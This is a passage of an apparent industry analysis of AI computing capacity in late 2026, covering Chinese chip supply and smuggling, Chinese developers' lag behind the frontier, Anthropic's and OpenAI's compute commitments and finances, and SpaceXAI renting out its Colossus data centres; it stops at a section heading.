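Under these limits, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has far less computing capacity than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements that in November 2026 the site had the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips and 170 MW of IT power, at a cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI puts the capacity of the site's Ascend 910B and 910C chips at about 7% of Colossus 2's, or about 5.5% after Colossus 2 grew later that month. Colossus 1 had passed Horinger's present size by early September 2024.

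The estimates also show how inefficiently the site turns electricity into compute:

81,000 H100e / 170 MW ≈ 480 H100e per MW

A site with Nvidia's GB200s gets about 1,210. Horinger costs about the same per gigawatt as Epoch AI's $38 billion estimate for data centres in general, so each unit of compute costs about 2.5 times as much as at a GB200 site. China could make up for some of this with more electricity and more money. But Horinger's planned growth is slow, and Epoch AI expects it to have 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when the largest US sites should have millions.

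Horinger is only one site. Chinese developers don't have to train on Huawei's chips, and many would prefer not to. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

Domestic chips are becoming more useful, though. DeepSeek optimised its V4 Preview model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham examines this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If those chips were as fast as the average Huawei chip of 2026, the cluster equalled about 29,000 H100s. That is enough to train a large model, but only slightly over a third of Horinger's computing power.

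### Imported, smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers can use more chips than Huawei produces, because they also get foreign ones. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were reportedly held in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. If so, China was keeping out chips equal to two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

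The number of chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, enough for about 80,000 H200s at $30,000 each. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that a US official told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached the mainland or Hong Kong.

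Smuggling probably matters more. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that over 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that is IT power, it equals 1 million to 1.8 million H100e, depending on the mix of chips, which is more than Huawei will make this year. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Much of that difference is innocent, since China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by their first destination, and many of the servers contain no AI chips. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers reaching China from Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000–450,000 each on average, far too much for an ordinary server. Nanos, Patel and Sherman work at SemiAnalysis, which sells the private data that the total is partly based on.

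Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the US Senate on 3 December that he didn't believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

Renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them, and for years it was usually legal. A Chinese developer could train a model in Malaysia on Nvidia's newest chips without importing any. The November rule is meant to end this for all but small jobs and has already had some effect. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. But Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

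Chinese executives disagree about how serious the shortage is. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the US restrictions. Huawei sells the alternative to Nvidia's chips, and its production figures don't support the claim.

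### How far behind the Chinese developers are

DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. The final training run of the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, used about $5.6 million of chip time, a figure that excludes experiments, staff and the cost of buying chips. Many people concluded from it that a frontier model no longer needed much compute. The leading US developers responded by adding compute faster than ever, and DeepSeek did not take the lead. Moonshot and Alibaba have since overtaken it among Chinese developers.

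Moonshot's Kimi K3 was four to five months behind the leader when it came out in July 2026. In Epoch AI's scores up to 2 August, Alibaba ranked just ahead of Google, which scored 154.6. By the points formula, Alibaba was less than seven months behind the leader. DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) ranked lower, so they were at least about seven months behind. Only Moonshot was clearly within the six-month range for a frontier-competitive developer, although Alibaba may have been too.

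Chinese developers make many of the best open-weight models, so the lag of open-weight models is a similar measure. The June figure of four months and the October figure of six to seven months for cyber capabilities measure different things, so they don't show that the overall gap grew.

These lags are shorter than the difference in compute would predict. Chinese developers publish little about their fleets, but suppose that one has a tenth of the leader's compute. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as estimated earlier, then:

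lag = log(10) / log(12) ≈ 0.93 years, or 11 months

To stay within four to five months of the leader, a developer would normally need between a third and a half of the leader's compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute must therefore get about four times as much out of each chip, or have some other advantage.

### Why the lag is so short

Efficient methods could provide a fourfold gain on their own. DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

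6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train. DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro with less than a tenth of the compute. It came out five months later, but at the usual rate of progress, that would reduce the compute needed by only a factor of 1.6. China's shortage of chips probably contributed to this efficiency, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the shortage to the spread of efficient open-weight models there.

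But efficiency better explains why Chinese developers beat Meta than why they stay close to OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek published its methods, so the leaders can use them too. To maintain a fourfold efficiency advantage, Chinese developers would have to keep finding methods the leaders lack.

Only a developer that is behind has the advantage of learning from stronger models. It can do this through *distillation*, which means training its model on another model's answers. DeepSeek tested this in its paper on R1, using a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model scored 47% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. When it was trained on R1's answers instead, it scored 72.6%, with much less compute.

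Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with all three, and its figures don't show how much their models improved from this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since tightened their limits on training with their models' outputs. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that the US government has also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. If distillation accounts for much of the Chinese developers' short lag, these limits should lengthen it.

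Published research also saves compute because it lets followers skip some experiments. A follower that put half of its research and development compute into final training runs, instead of OpenAI's 9.6%, could do runs of the same size with about a fifth of OpenAI's total. Real savings seem to be smaller. A developer with MiniMax's share of 22.6% would need 42% of OpenAI's total, and one with Z.ai's 12.3% would need 78%.

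Some of the apparent closeness arises because the measurements leave out stronger models that US companies have not released. The longer lag in cyber capabilities also suggests that the general index overstates the abilities of open-weight models in at least one important field, perhaps because developers tune them to well-known benchmarks. Indices also don't measure how many customers a developer can serve. A company short of chips can stay near the top of the rankings by publishing its model's parameters for others to run on their own hardware, but it earns much less that way.

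Smuggled chips and compute rented abroad also make the compute gap smaller than Huawei's output suggests, and Moonshot may well have more than a tenth of a US leader's compute. The data can't show how much each explanation contributes, but distillation and undercounted compute seem the most important for the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic. Distillation and published research both depend on someone else reaching the frontier first.

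The November rule should provide a better test of the lag formula. If the rule limits Chinese developers to doubling their compute each year while the leaders quadruple theirs, the formula would put Moonshot about eight months behind by summer 2027. If Moonshot is still only four or five months behind then, and hasn't found another source of chips, a follower needs much less compute than the formula implies.

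## Renting and paying for capacity: OpenAI and Anthropic

American developers can buy any chip on the market if they can pay for it. A gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $38 billion, while Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue times twelve) was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Even so, forecasters expect Anthropic and OpenAI to have about 5 GW each by the end of 2026, nearly all of it using other companies' buildings and chips.

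Anthropic had to describe its contracts when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it three times in November. Outsiders still depend on announcements and press reports to learn about OpenAI's contracts.

### Getting chips without buying them

Most of this capacity comes through cloud contracts. A cloud company buys the chips, and the developer pays to use them. A customer renting a few hundred chips can often leave at short notice, but no cloud company would build a gigawatt on those terms. It asks for a take-or-pay contract, under which the developer owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists Anthropic's minimums as of 2 November:

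| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

Anthropic must buy $121.3 billion of services from Google by July 2033 or pay the shortfall. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), it can end these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. It can also cancel any part of the Microsoft capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

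Suppliers often invest in the developers that rent from them. In the spring of 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Amazon about $5 billion. Google offered up to $20 billion more and Amazon up to $15 billion more, both with conditions. Critics call such deals circular because some of the money returns to the suppliers as rent. But even the full $50 billion would cover less than a quarter of what Anthropic owes the two companies, so the rest has to come from customers or other investors. In OpenAI's deal with AMD, the developer gets shares in the supplier instead. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares at almost no cost as OpenAI installs AMD's chips.

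A developer can also lease chips from a company that exists only to own them. Hutcheson describes how Anthropic obtained more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs this way:

1. Anthropic agreed to lease the chips for five years.
2. On the strength of that lease, a new company called AI XPV Platform arranged to borrow $34.5 billion from investors, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages.
3. AI XPV buys the chips in about 16 stages and leases them to Anthropic.
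4. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips.

Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, guarantees most of the debt, up to about $29 billion. The largest group of guaranteed lenders receives 5.75% interest on $24 billion. Lenders without the guarantee receive 8.5% and are repaid last. If the guarantee accounted for the whole difference in rates, it would save about $660 million a year on the $24 billion. Hutcheson treats the difference as an upper limit on the guarantee's effect, since the order of repayment also affects the rate.

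The buildings have similar financing. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack doesn't pay.

Anthropic can also postpone some of its rent. In a separate lease, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in the contract that the notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic postponed $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

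### Revenue, funding and capacity

All of these arrangements depend on revenue that the developer hasn't earned yet. As revenue grows, investors and lenders provide more money. The developer spends it on capacity, which lets it train better models and serve more customers, and this increases revenue further. Anthropic's costs for compute and infrastructure were about double its revenue in the first half of 2025, according to Zinner. Over the next year those costs roughly quadrupled, but revenue grew 14-fold, so they equalled 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

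Developers have to order capacity years before they know how much they will sell. In December 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that ordering too little would send customers to competitors and ordering too much could leave the company unable to pay. Amodei planned for a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A company that plans this way should expect to be short of chips most of the time, because growth will usually be faster than planned.

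Customers can reduce their spending much more quickly than the developer can cut its costs. Businesses that pay by usage provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic's compute and lease payments come to $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026.

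A late data centre or a disappointing model also interrupts the loop, and the conditions on the suppliers' money make both problems worse. Google can defer funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon releases its funding in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones. A fall in sales or a delayed site would therefore reduce Anthropic's funding when it was most likely to need it.

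### OpenAI's memo to investors

In an April 2026 memo, "Compute is the ballgame", OpenAI argued that greater capacity would decide its competition with Anthropic. OpenAI planned to have 30 GW by 2030. It considered Anthropic already well behind and expected it to have only 3–4 GW at the end of 2026.

Anthropic also says in its prospectus that its ability to build frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", according to Forlini. But the memo's forecast for Anthropic soon looked too low. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion in February, and by May Anthropic's was more than $47 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's position, because cloud companies charge it fees on nearly half of its sales. Even so, Anthropic was growing much faster than OpenAI with less capacity, and it could use that growth to get more.

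Anthropic did so within weeks. Its funding announcement in May listed agreements with Amazon for up to 5 GW and with Google and Broadcom for another 5 GW. A contract with SpaceX provided chips that were already running. By October, forecasts of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2026 had risen to 5 GW. The investment analyst Peterson (2026) added up its deals and expected it to have more than 30 GW by the end of the decade, as much as OpenAI was planning.

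OpenAI had more capacity than Anthropic in April, but that lead wasn't decisive by August, when the two companies' best models had almost the same score. The memo treated Anthropic's capacity as a future limit on its sales, but for most of 2026 the stronger effect was that sales determined how much capacity Anthropic could get.

### Anthropic's shortage and its third quarter

Growth also left Anthropic short of chips. The company had already introduced weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers in August 2025, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of them. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* gives three options for a developer in this position: limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive compute elsewhere. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic bought more, and its costs rose sharply:

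| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about 72% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

The first-quarter costs are approximate because they come from subtracting second-quarter costs from a rounded half-year figure. For every dollar it spent on compute, Anthropic earned slightly more than $2 in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third.

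Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the two main causes were $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Spending 12% less on the short-term compute would also have avoided the loss.

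Revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes this mainly to users' dislike of several versions of Claude Opus, Claude Fable's problems with data retention, and competition from OpenAI's impressive Astra. Summer may also be a slow season. A chip shortage could have limited sales too, but the accounts don't separate these effects. If weak demand had been the only problem, Anthropic would have had less reason to pay extra for short-term capacity, although some of that capacity may have gone to research.

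Investors kept funding Anthropic after one expensive quarter. In mid-November its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and investors bought 1,127 million at $83. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the sale, before fees, and another $26.0 billion from seven suppliers: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026).

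### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

News reports in October put Anthropic's commitments at between $542 billion and about $800 billion. The first version of the prospectus left the total blank, so reporters added up the contracts themselves, and they didn't all include the same ones.

Forlini's total of $542–567 billion consists of $417 billion in commitments, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for TPU capacity that suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. It leaves out the chip leases. Most of the higher totals can be rebuilt from the individual contracts:

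| Contracts | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI | $389.9 billion | $389.9 billion |
| Other cloud companies, including Nscale and Lambda | about $85 billion | about $475 billion |
| Chip leases from Broadcom | $161.2 billion | about $636 billion |
| TPU capacity for 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion | $761–786 billion |

The last line is close to Mowshowitz's "roughly $800b". The lease figure comes from *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Kahn's maximum of $750 billion would fit if the leases were counted at $125.2 billion, a smaller figure that Forlini also reports.

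On 2 November, Anthropic published its own figure for its total commitments, $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. An amendment on 10 November raised this to $900.9 billion. Anthropic's totals are higher than those in the press, probably because they include deals signed in October and leases that reporters had missed. Its table of commitments still excludes the TPU capacity for 2028–2031, which would bring the total to $1.03–1.05 trillion.

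Only $70.7 billion of this is due in the first year. Anthropic expects the amount to reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. It may never have to pay some of the total, because either side can cancel the SpaceXAI contracts at 90 days' notice from early 2027, and other commitments depend on sites that don't exist yet. The minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which make up $276.2 billion of the total, are much harder to get out of.

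### Suppliers that are also rivals

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop AI models that compete with Claude. The prospectus warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's, and that supplying Anthropic gives them insight into its business. Google has the clearest conflict, because Google DeepMind can't use the TPUs that Google rents to Anthropic.

The large cloud companies would lose only a small share of their revenue if they treated Anthropic badly and it left. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares Anthropic's yearly commitment to each supplier with that supplier's revenue. The commitment equals 1.5% of Amazon's revenue, 2.1% of Microsoft's and 4.1% of Alphabet's. For Broadcom, Akamai, SpaceX and Nscale it is 39% or more, so these companies would lose a much larger share of their revenue if Anthropic left or couldn't pay.

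Owning part of Anthropic gives the large companies a stronger reason to keep it supplied with computing capacity. Amazon valued its stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic must spend with it over ten years. Amazon seems unlikely to risk that investment to free some chips for its own models. It has little formal control over Anthropic, because its shares carry almost no votes and the agreements cap its holding at 12%.

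Anthropic protects itself mainly by using several suppliers. Its software assigns work to Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD as if they were one pool, so it can move some work elsewhere if one supplier is late. This took years to develop, according to the prospectus. A general shortage of chips would still affect the whole pool.

Anthropic's next step is Anthropic Direct, which Forlini describes as the company setting up its own data centres. However, other companies will find the land and power, provide the buildings and run them. Anthropic will lease the computing equipment for $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. It expects to save money in the long run and depend less on its competitors, but it takes on more of the risk that a cloud company normally carries, such as paying for chips that newer ones have made uncompetitive.

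Securing capacity directly gives Anthropic more control over where and how that capacity is built, but the company still depends on rivals for chips and credit. Google designs the TPUs that go into the Fluidstack sites and guarantees rent there.

### If revenue growth halves

Anthropic's fixed payments make its finances very sensitive to growth. Suppose it pays the $70.7 billion that falls due between October 2026 and September 2027, and buys no other compute. In the third quarter its other costs, without the donation charges, came to about a third of revenue. If that share stays the same, then:

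money left = ⅔ × revenue − $70.7 billion

The results, in billions of dollars, depend on how fast revenue grows each quarter:

| Growth per quarter | Revenue over the year | Other costs | Compute and lease payments | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47%, as in the third quarter | 194 | 65 | 71 | 58 |
| 23%, half as fast | 118 | 39 | 71 | 8 |
| None | 68 | 23 | 71 | −26 |

If growth halved, Anthropic's revenue would be 39% lower, but the money left over would be 87% lower. It could still pay its bills but couldn't afford much more, and the short-term compute it bought in the third quarter would cost $20 billion over a full year. Its contracted capacity would keep arriving, so it wouldn't fall behind the frontier immediately, but it would lose the ability to buy more when a rival expanded or a data centre was late.

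Halved growth is a moderate scenario, since revenue would still more than double in a year. No company can grow 47% a quarter for long, and Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline.

Anthropic's payments rise after the first year. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's $70.7 billion, they average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030. To cover them and its other costs, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $176 billion. In the halved-growth case, its annualized revenue would reach $157 billion by September 2027 and pass $176 billion one quarter later.

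If Anthropic's revenue stayed at the third quarter's level, the company would lose about $26 billion in the first year and $72 billion a year after that. It had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sales added about $117.6 billion more. At that rate of loss, the money would run out late in 2030. Anthropic could delay this by borrowing or cancelling contracts, but a price war would make it happen sooner.

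### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI took larger risks earlier. It spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, more than its reported revenue of about $13 billion. That November its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. They included $250 billion with Microsoft and a reported $300 billion with Oracle. By February 2026 OpenAI was reportedly telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The figures cover different periods and probably count different things, so the change doesn't prove that OpenAI cancelled $800 billion of contracts. But the lower figure is a better guide to what it expected to spend on compute this decade.

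On that basis, the two companies have become similar in scale. Anthropic's commitments to the end of 2030 are already three-quarters of OpenAI's planned spending, and Anthropic will probably add to them. OpenAI is still spending more. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, while Anthropic spent about $19 billion in the first nine months of that year.

OpenAI's expansion has also fallen short of its plans at some sites, notably Abilene, and in November the company was discussing lower expectations for 2027. Without a document like Anthropic's prospectus, outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's plan consists of take-or-pay contracts. This matters a lot if growth slows, because OpenAI can cheaply drop a site it has only identified but would still owe minimum payments under those contracts even if the chips stood idle.

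## SpaceXAI: a developer that built capacity fast and rents it to rivals

Some of the capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice in 2026 belongs to a direct competitor, SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. SpaceXAI built data centres faster than anyone, and SpaceX now rents much of that capacity to Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI. This suggests that capacity alone does not keep a developer at the frontier, because if it did, SpaceXAI would have had good reason to keep those chips for itself.

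### What the early lead was expected to bring

From September 2024 to June 2025, SpaceXAI, then called xAI, had the largest AI data centre in the world. Its managers expected this to lead to better models. In the prospectus for its June 2026 share sale, SpaceX told investors that for complex reasoning and agent work, compute is "directly correlated with the quality of intelligence". It also claimed to build faster and at lower cost than its rivals.

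SpaceX said it was the first company to deploy a single gigawatt-scale training cluster, but Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site reached a gigawatt before Colossus 2 did. The two Memphis sites together would have come to about a gigawatt, but SpaceX's engineers had trouble using them as one cluster.

### Grok's standing on release

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July. Neither set a record on Epoch AI's capability index. Poor training methods don't seem to be the reason, since Mertens and colleagues found no clear sign that xAI used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI or Anthropic.

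In 2025 xAI used less than half of the computing capacity at Colossus 1, according to IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times report. xAI's chip count therefore greatly overstated the compute that went into Grok.

Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, was about seven months behind the leader. It was the first model SpaceXAI trained with Cursor, which makes AI coding tools (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Grok 4.6 followed in August. SpaceXAI claimed that it matched GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 (Hall, 2026, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*). *SpaceXAI debuts Grok 4.6 model to challenge rival frontier systems* (Ramesh, 2026) reported that it was also much cheaper for businesses to run than OpenAI's model.

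One outside ranking supports the claim. Grok 4.6 scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis Agentic Index, level with Claude Opus 5 and ahead of both models SpaceXAI had named, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). The index measures how well a model uses tools and completes multi-step tasks. Cursor's experience with coding agents should help most with this kind of work, so Grok 4.6 may have reached the frontier in agentic tasks without catching up in general.

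The next release, Grok 4.7, came in September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI had moved on to Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and SpaceXAI's managers were telling staff that the company was behind.

### Departures and the merger

On 2 February 2026, Elon Musk told xAI's staff in a memo that his rocket company, SpaceX, would acquire xAI, according to *The pressure is ramping up at Elon Musk's AI startup*. The merger valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. It was partly meant to give xAI access to SpaceX's money, infrastructure and engineering discipline, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up*.

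Six of xAI's founders had left by about the time of the merger, according to eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*. Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang followed in March, leaving only two of the original founding engineers. Managers from SpaceX and Tesla reviewed xAI's work and dismissed staff over weak results, and Musk admitted that the company "was not built right", according to Particle.news' *Musk Begins xAI Rebuild After Founder Exodus and Coding Shortfalls*. Ross Nordeen, the last founder to leave, abruptly lost access to the company's systems before SpaceX's share sale, according to *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk*, and only Musk remains. Musk had told staff in February that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones, according to Fortune (2026).

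SpaceXAI lost many employees besides its founders. By mid-May the pretraining team had fewer than five people, down from more than 20 a year earlier, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026). Epoch AI estimated the capacity of the two Memphis sites at about 840,000 H100e at the time, or more than 168,000 for each remaining team member. The project for Grok's coding model had at least four leaders within months, and someone accidentally deleted important training data.

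xAI also relied heavily on other developers' ideas. A former employee quoted in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* described its work as catching up, with almost no risky bets. 虎嗅网's article reports that xAI spent months training its coding model on Claude's answers. After Anthropic cut off access, engineers reportedly kept using Claude through personal accounts and a reseller until mid-May. By then Anthropic was already renting xAI's data centre. A developer that works this way can stay fairly close to the frontier, but extra chips won't put it in front.

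### Why Colossus 1 was hard to use for Grok

Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that SpaceX had struggled with Colossus 1's mix of chip generations, its ageing network, and the delay in communicating with two other campuses more than ten miles away. Constantin concludes that SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 because it couldn't make the site work for Grok. SpaceX's newer facilities use only one generation of chips, Nvidia's Blackwell.

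All three features slow down a large training run because the chips have to work in step. Each chip processes its share of the data, then the chips exchange results and update the model before any of them can continue. In the simplest case:

time per step = calculation time of the slowest chip + time to exchange results

Colossus 1 contains H100, H200 and GB200 chips, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. A GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so if both get the same amount of work, the GB200 finishes in 0.4 seconds what takes the H100 one second, then waits 0.6 seconds for the H100 to finish. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but the chips also differ in memory and need separately tuned programs.

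A slow network lengthens the exchange, the second part of each step, for every chip. If the calculation takes one second and the exchange takes a quarter of a second, the chips spend 20% of their time waiting. If an older network doubles the exchange time, they spend a third of their time waiting. Good software can hide part of this wait by starting the exchange before the calculation ends.

Distance adds a further delay. A signal in optical fibre takes about 80 microseconds to travel ten miles, compared with less than one microsecond to cross a large hall. These short delays can add up, because one exchange can involve many messages sent in sequence. Links between campuses also usually carry much less data than links inside a building.

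These problems matter much less to a tenant that runs models for customers. Each copy of a model runs on a small group of chips and answers its own requests, so a slow group just answers fewer of them. A tenant can put large models on the GB200s and smaller ones on the H100s. A customer who waits several seconds for an answer won't notice an 80-microsecond delay. Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, said the company would use Colossus for inference, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). Anthropic also already had software to spread work across different kinds of chip.

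SpaceX described the rented capacity as "unused" in its prospectus, which is compatible with Constantin's explanation. SpaceXAI moved Grok's training to Colossus 2 because of the mixed chips, and that left much of Colossus 1 idle.

### The contracts

In 2025, several executives suggested renting out idle chips to recover some of the cost. Musk refused until Anthropic approached him in April 2026. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that the first agreement, in May, gave Anthropic all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 MW of capacity. SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), also mentions capacity at Colossus 2. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026. The total is nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing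 Deal* (2026).

Anthropic and SpaceX then enlarged the deal several times up to October. Anthropic's prospectus puts the maximum at $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which should happen in December.

In June, Google agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX. Google could have ended the contract if SpaceX hadn't provided them by 30 September, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Reflection AI, a roughly two-year-old developer of open models, rents Nvidia's GB300 chips at Colossus 2. Nvidia invested about $800 million in Reflection last year (Constantin, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, 2026), so Nvidia has helped fund a company that rents its chips.

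| Contract | Price per month | Period | Total if it runs to the end | When 90 days' notice is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms of May 2026 | $1.25 billion | May 2026 to May 2029 | nearly $45 billion | after an initial six months |
| Anthropic, enlarged terms | about $3.1 billion | into 2029 | up to $120.5 billion | from January and March 2027 |
| Google | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | about $30 billion | after 31 December 2026 |
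| Reflection AI | $150 million | July 2026 to the end of 2029 | $6.3 billion | after the first three months |

SpaceX is far from certain to receive the totals in the table. It signed all three original agreements, worth about $81 billion together, in the second quarter of 2026. But the quarter's cloud agreements added only $14.1 billion of contracted sales, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The smaller figure probably excludes payments that a customer could avoid by giving notice.

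SpaceX charges a great deal for this flexibility. Google's price works out at about $8,400 per chip per month, or $11.50 an hour. If the chips are GB200s, they need about 230 MW:

$920 million × 12 / 230 MW ≈ $48 million per MW per year

Google's rent is more than four times the $10–12 million that Cleanview expects an AI data centre to earn. At Epoch AI's average cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, the rent would pay for building the same capacity in less than ten months, before running costs.

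Google described its deal as bridge capacity to meet unexpectedly high demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents. Anthropic needed chips even more urgently. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how Anthropic had been making subscribers use up their limits faster during the busiest hours. A REIT is a company that owns property and earns income by renting it out. Alderson considers three explanations for the deals and thinks all three are probably true: SpaceX wanted to improve its accounts before its share sale, chips were scarce, and SpaceX is unusually good at building data centres.

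### If either side gave notice

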